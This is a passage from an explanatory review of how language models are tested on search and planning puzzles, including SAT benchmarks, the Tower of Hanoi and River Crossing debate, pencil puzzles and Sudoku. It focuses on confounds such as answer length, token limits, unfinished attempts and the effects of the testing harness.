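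Solver difficulty did not consistently predict the accuracy of three language models tested on formulas with 12 to 30 variables. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on formulas that are easy for solvers, but Llama 4 Maverick was 32 points less accurate on them. Overall, the difference was 1.7 points. The models only had to answer yes or no, and none was a reasoning model like R1, so the results don't establish whether solver difficulty matters for models that do search.

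Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in another set of formulas, which leaves their logic unchanged. These formulas encode the textbook fact that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%, while Llama 4's barely changed. Llama 3.3 may have recognised the standard way of writing these formulas. Random 3-SAT avoids this confound because its formulas have no standard arrangement.

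### Stories, formulas and graphs

The form of the problem affected R1 too. Its written reasoning was an orderly search on bare formulas but was less structured on the food stories, where it struggled to turn the preferences into clauses. The form made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo, probably because it solved few hard instances either way.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they turned formulas into graph problems. The task is to decide whether a limited number of points can touch every line in a network, which is possible exactly when the original formula has a solution. With 25 variables, GPT-5 solved 79% of pairs of formulas but about 27% of the matching pairs of graph problems. The translation also makes the problem longer, so unfamiliar notation may be only part of the reason for the drop.

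*SATBench* is a benchmark of 2,100 story puzzles. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated formulas, had GPT-4o turn them into puzzles, and used a language model to translate each puzzle back into a formula so that a solver could check the answer. Human reviewers of 100 examples found the backgrounds correct in all of them and the clause translations correct in 97%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 89.4% of the puzzles correctly, but only 65.0% of the unsolvable ones with more than 30 clauses, where guessing would get 50%.

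SATBench has no threshold like that of random 3-SAT. Its formulas average 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses, and many clauses have fewer than three options. The paper's example of an unsolvable formula needs no search, since each clause forces the next value until two of them conflict. SATBench sets difficulty by the number of clauses, so harder puzzles are also longer, and a falling score could come from failures in either search or careful reading.

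A correct yes/no answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning on any of these tests. On SATBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 83.0% of the solvable puzzles solvable, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, found its reasoning valid for only 46.1%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) therefore scores the answer and the proposed assignment separately. In its tests, Llama 3.3 called 88.3% of unsolvable formulas solvable.

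### Where scores stand

The best current results on SATBench are above 90%. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested models on 525 of its puzzles and reported 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 14.1%, far below chance on a yes/no question, because fewer than a fifth of its answers were in a readable format. After Sun and Meel trained it to write formulas for a solver, it scored 97.2%, which is a good result for translating puzzles, though the solver did the searching.

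Small random formulas are no longer very hard for language models either. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both solved a formula near the threshold, with 12 variables and 52 clauses, by writing out a backtracking search.

Larger formulas are still difficult for the models tested so far. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models formulas with up to 140 variables. To prevent guessing from the ratio of clauses to variables, they paired each unsolvable formula with a version made solvable by a tiny edit, such as removing a "not" or deleting one clause. A model earned credit only if it got both versions right. Always answering "solvable" would give 50% accuracy but earn no credit, and random guessing would earn 25%.

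Most ordinary models scored below 20% on problems with 25 or more variables. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished in time. The 35% must exclude unfinished runs, because otherwise it could not exceed about 20%. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, which needs no backtracking.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better. A new test would need much larger formulas than Hazra and colleagues used, to leave room for improvement. It would also need to allow enough time and tokens that running out of either is not mistaken for an inability to search.

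## Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing: when the length of the answer is the difficulty

Output length is also central to the best-known dispute about isolated tests. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough, and suggested that these models may be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied that the tests mostly measured how long a model could write without making a mistake, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

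### Four puzzles with adjustable size

The Apple team first compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics tests. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models when they could use the same number of tokens over several attempts. The reasoning models had a clear lead on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school competition, and a larger one on the 2025 questions.

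The lead may have grown because the questions got harder and long reasoning helped more. But people scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while the models scored lower, so contamination may have inflated the models' scores on the older questions. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a fixed set of exam questions, because they can't make the questions harder while holding everything else constant.

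The team therefore turned to four puzzles whose rules fit in a short prompt and whose moves a simulator can check one by one:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a strip with one empty square. They only move forward, either by sliding into the empty square or by jumping over one checker of the other colour.
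- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

Each model answered 25 times at each size, with an output budget of 64,000 tokens. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, though the answer did not have to be the shortest possible. The team removed answers that did not follow the requested format, so a percentage may be based on fewer than 25 answers. For example, R1's 18.2% at eight disks fits 4 correct answers out of 22, since no score out of 25 gives that percentage.

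On small puzzles, the ordinary models were about as accurate as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight (127 and 255 moves). In River Crossing, they failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Near the point of failure, their reasoning also got shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left.

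Shojaee and colleagues also put a recursive program for Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised the team, since finding a solution should take much more work than following one.

### What an extra disk adds

To move *n* disks, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

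The puzzle can also be solved without recursion. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between, only one legal move leaves it in place. With an even number of disks, the smallest goes from the first peg to the second, then the third, then back to the first. With an odd number, it goes the other way. A solver who knows this rule never has to search for a move, so extra disks make the answer longer without making any single decision harder.

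But a long answer gives a model more chances to slip, just as an exercise with ten additions does. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, apply the same reasoning to these puzzles. With an independent error rate of ε per move, a solution of *L* moves succeeds with probability

P(success) = (1 − ε)ᴸ.

If each move is right with probability 0.999, the formula gives 0.77 at 8 disks, 0.36 at 10 and 0.02 at 12.

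Real errors don't seem to be independent. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on the first moves of a 10-disk solution, varying how many moves they had to give. The prompt included a rule for working out which disk to move from the binary form of the move number, and the disks were relabelled at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell as the required number of moves grew, and the independent-error formula fitted poorly.

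Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Small errors in attention add up along the text until they are large enough to change the output. The resulting formula has two parameters: *r*, which reflects the basic error rate, and *q*, the number of directions in which an error can go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

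P(success) = 1 − exp(−1/(*r*L²)).

The table compares the two formulas after setting *r* so that they agree at 8 disks.

| Disks | Moves | Success with independent errors | Success with errors that add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

On a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, the last column would look like a sudden collapse, although only the length of the answer changes. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted eight kinds of task well, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A curve with two parameters can fit many declines, so the good fit is only moderate support for their explanation. The Hanoi test is stronger evidence that length matters, because the number of disks stayed at 10 and the models had the rule.

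An abrupt drop in accuracy therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again reported abrupt drops. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and took abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching. But in the independent-error formula they give for Hanoi, the exponent is the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each disk, so even a person who knew the rule and made one mistake in every thousand moves would show a steep drop.

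### One puzzle per size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but the standard Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle at each size, because the same stack always starts on the same peg. All 25 answers at a given size are therefore answers to the same question. Mannem and colleagues permuted the puzzle's elements to make more, but got only 60 Hanoi puzzles for sizes 1 to 10. That is six per size, which matches the number of ways to order three pegs. The same benchmark has 4,208 River Crossing puzzles.

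Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so models have probably seen its solution many times. The Apple team says that the algorithms for all four puzzles are probably in the training data, and suggests that the models did worse on River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web. If that is right, familiarity affected the scores, and the puzzles did not remove the confound that led the team to abandon mathematics tests.

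### Is the answer too long to write?

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argued, among other things, that the models ran out of tokens. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens in the required format, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. An earlier version put the limit at seven or eight disks, close to where the models failed, because it assumed that a model rewrote its list of moves at every step. Models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate.

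The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. But the corrected calculation shows that the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12 disks. They also point out that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 at eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 at ten.

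Lawsen's revised argument is that models decide to stop early because the answer is getting too long. Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), which partially reproduces the Apple study, gives this some support. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then print a wrong list of moves without working it out. Chan thinks this is why models write less reasoning for larger puzzles. It may also be why Claude's first error came before move 50 at 12 disks but after move 100 at 10, which Shojaee and colleagues cite as evidence of inconsistent reasoning. But Chan observed this behaviour only from nine disks, and accuracy was already falling at seven and eight.

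Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models know the rule, or at least remember a program that uses it. Shojaee and colleagues respond that programs and other tools would reveal nothing about reasoning on puzzles with such familiar solutions. They compare using them to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. But writing out the moves tests only whether a model can carry out a familiar algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the model can devise one either.

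### Randomness and the supplied algorithm

In its reply to critics, the Apple team also considered whether randomness caused the failures. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, R1 always picked the most likely token and failed every attempt at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks and none at nine. The team concluded that random choice over a long answer was not the main cause of failure.

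That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not rule out accumulating errors. A model at temperature zero still makes a mistake whenever the most likely token is wrong, and a longer answer gives it more chances to do so. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation depends on errors inside the model, which remain without random sampling.

Critics also suspected that supplying the Hanoi algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. But unlike the Hanoi algorithm, the one they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every checker in every position and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to do the whole search. The result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known plan. Checker Jumping has an optimal strategy that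 needs no backtracking, and *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, includes it in the prompt.

### Crossings with no solution

The most serious error in the original study concerned River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the condition for a solution to exist. If the boat holds four or more people, any number of pairs can cross. If it holds *k* people and *k* is three or less, at most 2*k* − 1 pairs can cross, which is five pairs for a boat that holds three. The Apple team used a boat for three in all puzzles with more than three pairs, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution.

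Those River Crossing puzzles have no solution, so a score of zero on them is not evidence about a model's ability. The prompt asked only for a list of crossings, and a model that correctly said the crossing was impossible would still score zero. But in the random 3-SAT tests, a model could answer that no solution existed.

The current version of the Apple paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It explains that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure, but does not say outright that the excluded puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues say the finding stands because the models they tested already failed at three pairs.

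Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro solvable river crossings, with 10 attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two. The models the Apple team tested had failed at three pairs on nearly the same prompts, so that failure was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no one breaks the safety rule. The method takes 197 crossings, close to the researchers' reported figure of up to 200.

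The model wrote out the long answer to the 100-pair river crossing without error, which suggests that length is not the only cause of failure in Hanoi. In the crossing, a model only has to remember which pair goes next, while in Hanoi it has to keep track of which disk is on top of each peg. This makes an error more likely at each step, and the risk adds up over the answer.

The hardest crossings for Gemini 2.5 Pro had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Their solutions are much shorter than Hanoi's, but the solver has to find one of the few safe plans, so these puzzles come closer to testing search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare them with the hard region in random satisfiability problems. The comparison rests on two settings with 10 attempts each. It is also undermined by their claim that larger groups with the same boat have more solutions, because by their own rule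 these have none.

### Splitting the answer into steps

If long answers cause the failures, it should help to ask for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on Hanoi by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asking for a fixed number of moves, and using the resulting position in the next prompt. They made 10 attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Success still fell as the number of disks grew, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks on, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting any closer to the goal.

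*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had models play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves, showed the new position after each move and kept the full history in view, so the models no longer had to remember where the disks were. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended thinking, failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to loop. At eight disks, when they came back to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

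A possible reason is that splitting the answer into shorter pieces also leaves the model without the overall plan. A model that writes the whole solution can recall a familiar sequence from the start, but a model prompted partway through has to work out the next move from the position of the disks. Neither research team says that it included the solution rule in these prompts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not produce long reasoning, and each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

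MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards answers that run to more than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, because both are signs that the model has become confused. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

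P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Suppose the model gets each move right with probability *p* = 0.999. Requiring a lead of one vote is the same as not voting, and the chance of getting through 20 disks is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two raises it to 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of sampling.

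Voting accounted for most of the success at this scale. The model's error rate on short answers was around one in a thousand and did not rise with the number of disks. With one call per move and no voting, it would therefore solve eight disks about three times in four but would probably fail at 12. The table lists the Hanoi experiments.

| Experiment | Solution rule in the prompt | Moves per reply | Result |
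|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Tested with and without | All | Failure from about 8 disks either way |
| Raju and Netrapalli | Yes | All that the prompt asks for | Accuracy falls as the number of moves grows |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Apparently not | A fixed number | Failure from about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues | Apparently not | One | Failure earlier than with a single long answer |
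| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | One, with voting | 20 disks without error |

MAKER's success reflects the harness, the software around a model in a test, as much as the model itself. The researchers deliberately supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with it. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, so the experiment is mainly interesting as a way to make unreliable steps reliable.

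### The part of the finding that stands

The evidence still supports a narrower version of the Apple study's claim about Hanoi. Reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools and answering in one go, made mistakes within a few hundred moves, with most of their output budget unused. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The ability being tested is accurate execution, which means following a known procedure for many steps while keeping track of the state. In the product model of a score, the search factor for Hanoi is close to 1 and the length factor falls towards zero, so the collapse in scores is not evidence about the models' ability to search.

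Whether accurate execution matters depends on the use. Chan argues that a sensible person would not write out 1,023 moves by hand either, but would write a script, and that knowing when to do so is part of intelligence. Meyerson and colleagues reply that some work depends on long, error-free chains of steps, and that removing code from the test is a good way to study it. Both positions allow Hanoi to be used as a test of execution, and Raju and Netrapalli's version is a better one because it changes the number of moves without changing the number of disks.

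The claim about planning has to rest on the shorter puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the models the Apple team tested collapsed with four checkers of each colour. The solution takes 24 moves, and the board has only 630 possible arrangements, so length is an unlikely cause. Utsho and colleagues included this puzzle in their tests of newer models, but the scoring program they describe accepts jumps over checkers of the same colour, which the rules forbid. Of the failures on the four puzzles, this one has had the least scrutiny, and it is the best remaining evidence for the Apple team's claim.

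## Pencil puzzles and Sudoku: the effect of feedback and token limits

Pencil puzzles are grid puzzles that people solve on paper, such as Sudoku. They test search better than Tower of Hanoi does, because no simple rule gives the next move and many different puzzles exist at every size. In Norinori, for example, the solver shades two cells in each outlined region so that every shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell. A cell's partner may lie in the next region, so each choice limits the choices in neighboring regions, and a mistake may not cause a contradiction until several regions later.

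The rules of a pencil puzzle fit in a few lines, and a program can check each move and confirm that the puzzle has exactly one solution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles but only 5.7% of the hardest (6 out of 105). Harder puzzles often had bigger grids, so some of the drop may come from the added reading and writing.

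### Pencil Puzzle Bench

In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 language models on 300 puzzles, 15 of each of 20 kinds. Waugh chose the puzzles from a collection of 62,231 that enthusiasts had shared on the website puzz.link. For each kind, five have short solutions, five medium and five long. Enthusiasts consider it bad manners to post solutions, so the models have probably not seen the answers.

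In the one-shot mode, a model received the rules, an example and the grid as text, and had to return the complete list of moves. Each move was a mouse click or drag, such as a left click at column 3, row 5. In the prompt, Waugh warns models to note how click coordinates relate to puzzle coordinates. Converting between them is probably a confound, because a model could solve the puzzle and still click on the wrong cells.

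In the step-by-step mode, models had tools to make moves, see the board, check it and clear it. The checker reported any rule violation, such as two adjacent shaded cells. If a model stopped before solving the puzzle, the software prompted it to continue. Half of the attempts took 29 turns or more, and the longest lasted over 14 hours.

### Feedback and reasoning effort

Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, solved 1 of 300 puzzles (0.3%) in one shot and 9 of 30 (30%) step by step. The 30 puzzles came from only four of the 20 kinds, but the model had solved none of those 30 in one shot, so the gain on the same puzzles is still 30 percentage points.

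The three strongest models played 84 puzzles step by step, covering all 20 kinds. Waugh's paper describes this as a 60-puzzle set, but its counts add up to 84, which matches *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement by Waugh's company, Approximate Labs. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 17 of them in one shot and 47 step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved only from 24 to 28.

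The table shows GPT-5.2 at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Solved in one shot (of 300) | One-shot attempts lost to technical errors | Solved step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Low | 7 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
| Medium | 28 | 0 | 7 of 30 |
| High | 62 | 3 | 11 of 30 |
| Highest | 81 | 132 | 47 of 84 |

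Waugh concludes that reasoning depth and learning from feedback are distinct abilities, and that models with weak one-shot scores gain most from feedback. The second claim holds for Claude Opus 4.6 but not in general, since GPT-5.2 without reasoning and most of the other weak models solved no puzzles step by step.

The large gain for Claude Opus 4.6 may also come from extra computation. One-shot attempts without extended thinking cost about 5 cents each, while step-by-step attempts cost nearly $11, so the model did far more computation in the second mode as well as receiving feedback. Waugh could have separated the two effects by giving the model the same amount of computation without the checker.

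Berdoz and colleagues compared different models and found that using more tokens did not mean better results. Kimi K2 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles and solved fewer of them. This seems to conflict with Waugh's table, but Waugh compared one model with itself, which is a better test of whether more reasoning helps.

### Attempts that never finished

At the highest effort, GPT-5.2 lost 132 of its 300 one-shot attempts (44%, although Waugh's text gives 35%) to technical errors. The errors came after one to four hours, most often between two and three, so Waugh suspects a time limit on the provider's servers. The score is 27% if the lost attempts count as failures and 48% if they are left out, and it would have been 71% if they had all succeeded.

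Excluding attempts that end in an error overstates a model's score. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles, with a ten-minute limit per call. They first excluded attempts that ended in an error, then reran some of them. Kimi K3's score fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%, because models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest.

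Technical errors also affected step-by-step play. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 30 attempts, 9 succeeded, 1 failed and 20 ended in an error. Waugh also tested a version labelled "1m", presumably for a context limit of a million tokens. It finished every attempt and solved 11, so most of the 20 lost attempts would probably have failed anyway. Some other models' scores are almost useless as a measure of puzzle-solving. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has a reported score of 0% because all 30 of its attempts ended in errors.

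### Moves and patterns

The number of moves in the solution, which Waugh had used to sort the puzzles, accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The kind of puzzle accounted for 24%. The strongest of the three predictors, at about 39%, was how far zlib, a standard compression program, could shrink the list of moves.

A solution that compresses well contains repeated patterns, which a model may be able to continue once it has found part of the solution. One that compresses badly needs a new decision at almost every step. But compressibility may partly reflect the kind of puzzle, because some kinds use clicks and others use drags, and each has its own typical patterns.

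Models fail on Tower of Hanoi even though its solutions would also compress very well. But an eight-disk solution has 255 moves, while the median solution in Waugh's 300 puzzles has 54. For answers as short as Waugh's, length probably matters less than the decisions.

### Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested language models on three other sets of puzzles in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*. Sudoku-Extreme has Sudokus that need long chains of deduction, typically with about 56 of the 81 cells blank. Snowflake Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 6 on joined hexagons. Maze-Hard has 30-by-30-cell mazes whose shortest route has a length of at least 110.

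In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 puzzles from each set and solved none. In October 2026, three newer models tried 50 from each.

| Model (October 2026) | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The newer models are surely better, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. In October, Davis and colleagues used high reasoning effort, with limits of 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. They don't give the settings for April. The Snowflake puzzles also differed, and the April set included some with extra digits filled in.

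The April settings could have affected the scores a great deal, because the prompts told models to respond only with the finished grid. A model without hidden reasoning would have had to write the answer with no working. In Waugh's results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 1 of 300 pencil puzzles in one shot without extended thinking and 82 with it. If the April models had little room to reason, a score of zero on all three sets would not be surprising, even though these included Snowflake puzzles that the October models solved in a few thousand tokens.

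In many of the October failures on Sudoku-Extreme, the model never produced an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 puzzles, and the other two models failed on 6 and 11 puzzles because of provider errors.

| Model | Solved (of 50) | Lost to the token limit or provider errors | Other failures | Score if every lost attempt had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 82% |
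| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 11 | 17 | 66% |

Limits or errors caused 31 of the 67 failures. The lost puzzles were probably harder than average, so the last column probably overstates performance. Still, the ranking of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could change with a higher token limit. Most of the remaining wrong answers broke a row, column or box rule, which is better evidence that the model failed to solve the puzzle.

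A bigger problem with the Maze-Hard scores is that Davis and colleagues counted only shortest paths as correct, although their printed prompt asks only for a path from the start to the goal. The most common failure, with 14 to 21 cases per model, was a path that reached the goal but was longer than necessary. If those answers had counted, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would each have scored at least 54%, and GPT-6.1 Sol at least 40%.

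The next most common failure was a badly formed grid, with 16 to 18 cases per model, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. In the product model of a score, this is a format factor of about two thirds, which is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a maze.

### A small network that solves Sudoku

The paper by Davis and colleagues is mainly about a specialised network with roughly 800,000 parameters. After 13 minutes of training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, the network solved 99.988% of the 422,786 puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme test set.

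The network works on a table of the digits still possible in each cell. At each step it removes the digits it predicts are impossible. If the puzzle is still unsolved, the program around the network picks an undecided cell at random and fills in the digit the network scores highest. When the network detects a contradiction, the program restarts from the original puzzle. The program runs 64 attempts in parallel, for up to 1,000 rounds.

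This is a real search, which OpenXOR did not require, but the designers built much of it into the program. The network solved only about 11% of puzzles at the first step, before any guessing. Davis and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 1,000 times as many parameters, to write the completed grid directly. It was right 98.6% of the time when one cell was blank, but it solved none of 256 ordinary Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, even with 32 tries at each.

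The small network's ability is also narrow. For Maze-Hard, Davis and colleagues had to train a separate, larger network, which reached 99.8%. On Snowflake Sudoku, a network trained on puzzles with four to six hexagons solved 99.3% of those with seven but only 50.0% of those with ten. On ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer each puzzle's rules from examples, a simple adaptation stalled at about 36%.

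A near-perfect score on an isolated test is therefore not enough to show a general ability to search. A language model that solves Sudokus without special training gives better evidence of a general skill than a network that can do nothing else. But that difference could shrink, because Waugh offers the full collection of pencil puzzles, with step-by-step solutions, as training material for language models.

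### Whether feedback, tools and code belong to the ability

A program that searches on the model's behalf is a confound if the designer wants to measure how well the model can search in its own working, but using one is part of the skill if the designer wants to know whether the model can get a search problem solved.

The feedback in Pencil Puzzle Bench removes some confounds but also does part of the systematic search for the model. Displaying the board after each move spares the model from keeping track of it and reveals clicks on the wrong cell. The checker detects contradictions, but it only reports which rule was broken, so the model still has to work out which earlier move to undo. Unlimited resets also allow a lot of trial and error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved one puzzle after 214 tool calls and 62 resets.

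A version with the board display but no checker would show which of the two matters. In Tower of Hanoi, legal-move checks and a visible board did not improve results, so feedback doesn't always help.

Access to code changes the test more. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 search problems, such as graph and scheduling problems, with and without a Python environment that included solver programs. With the tools, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's, without extended thinking, rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. Without them, Sonnet scored below the 30.7% that a model would get by always answering that no solution exists.

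The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.7 moving from fifth to second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from eleventh to fourth, and Grok 4.20 from second to fifth. DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly improved. Pati and colleagues argue that testing with tool access also measures the skill of turning a problem described in words into a program that can search for the answer. With a solver available, the model's own search ability matters much less.

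Scores also depend on how many rounds of tool calls a model gets. Models could use up to eight. When Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded attempts as if only four had been available, some scores fell by up to 37 points. An actual four-round limit might have a smaller effect, because a model that knew about it could have submitted an answer sooner.

Harness effects of this size also appear outside puzzles. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes an even larger effect on a set of puzzle games.

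Some differences between harnesses may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) proposes rerunning the same model in the same harness and comparing the spread in results with the difference between harnesses. In its experiments, particular pairings of model and harness had real effects, but the direction depended on the model. Waugh ran each test only once, so small gaps, such as the four extra puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 solved with extended thinking and feedback, are weak evidence.

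*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers evaluating a model test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. It allows researchers evaluating a complete system as people will use it to treat the harness as part of what they are measuring.

### What a score must state

To make scores comparable, researchers need to describe the puzzles and how many there were, the reasoning effort, the token and time limits, and any tools or feedback. Besides the percentage solved, they should report how many attempts were correct, wrong or unfinished, and how many times they ran the test.

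Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of the first 50 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles in one call each, without tools, at high reasoning effort. The limits were 100,000 output tokens and one hour, and the token limit caused 14 of the 23 failures.

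## Disguised Blocksworld and ProofGrid: how small and how familiar the task language should be

Changing a puzzle's notation can change a model's score even when the puzzle, token limit and tools stay the same. Designers of tests that isolate one capability use a small task language to keep out world knowledge and leave fewer ways to make a syntax error, so that a wrong answer is more likely to come from bad reasoning.

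The drawback is that a model may never have seen the notation before. It then has to learn the rules from the prompt and follow them throughout its answer, which is a separate ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with invented languages, described in plain English without any sample output. Some models followed the rules far better than others. In the product model of a score, a tiny but unfamiliar language may therefore raise one factor and lower another.

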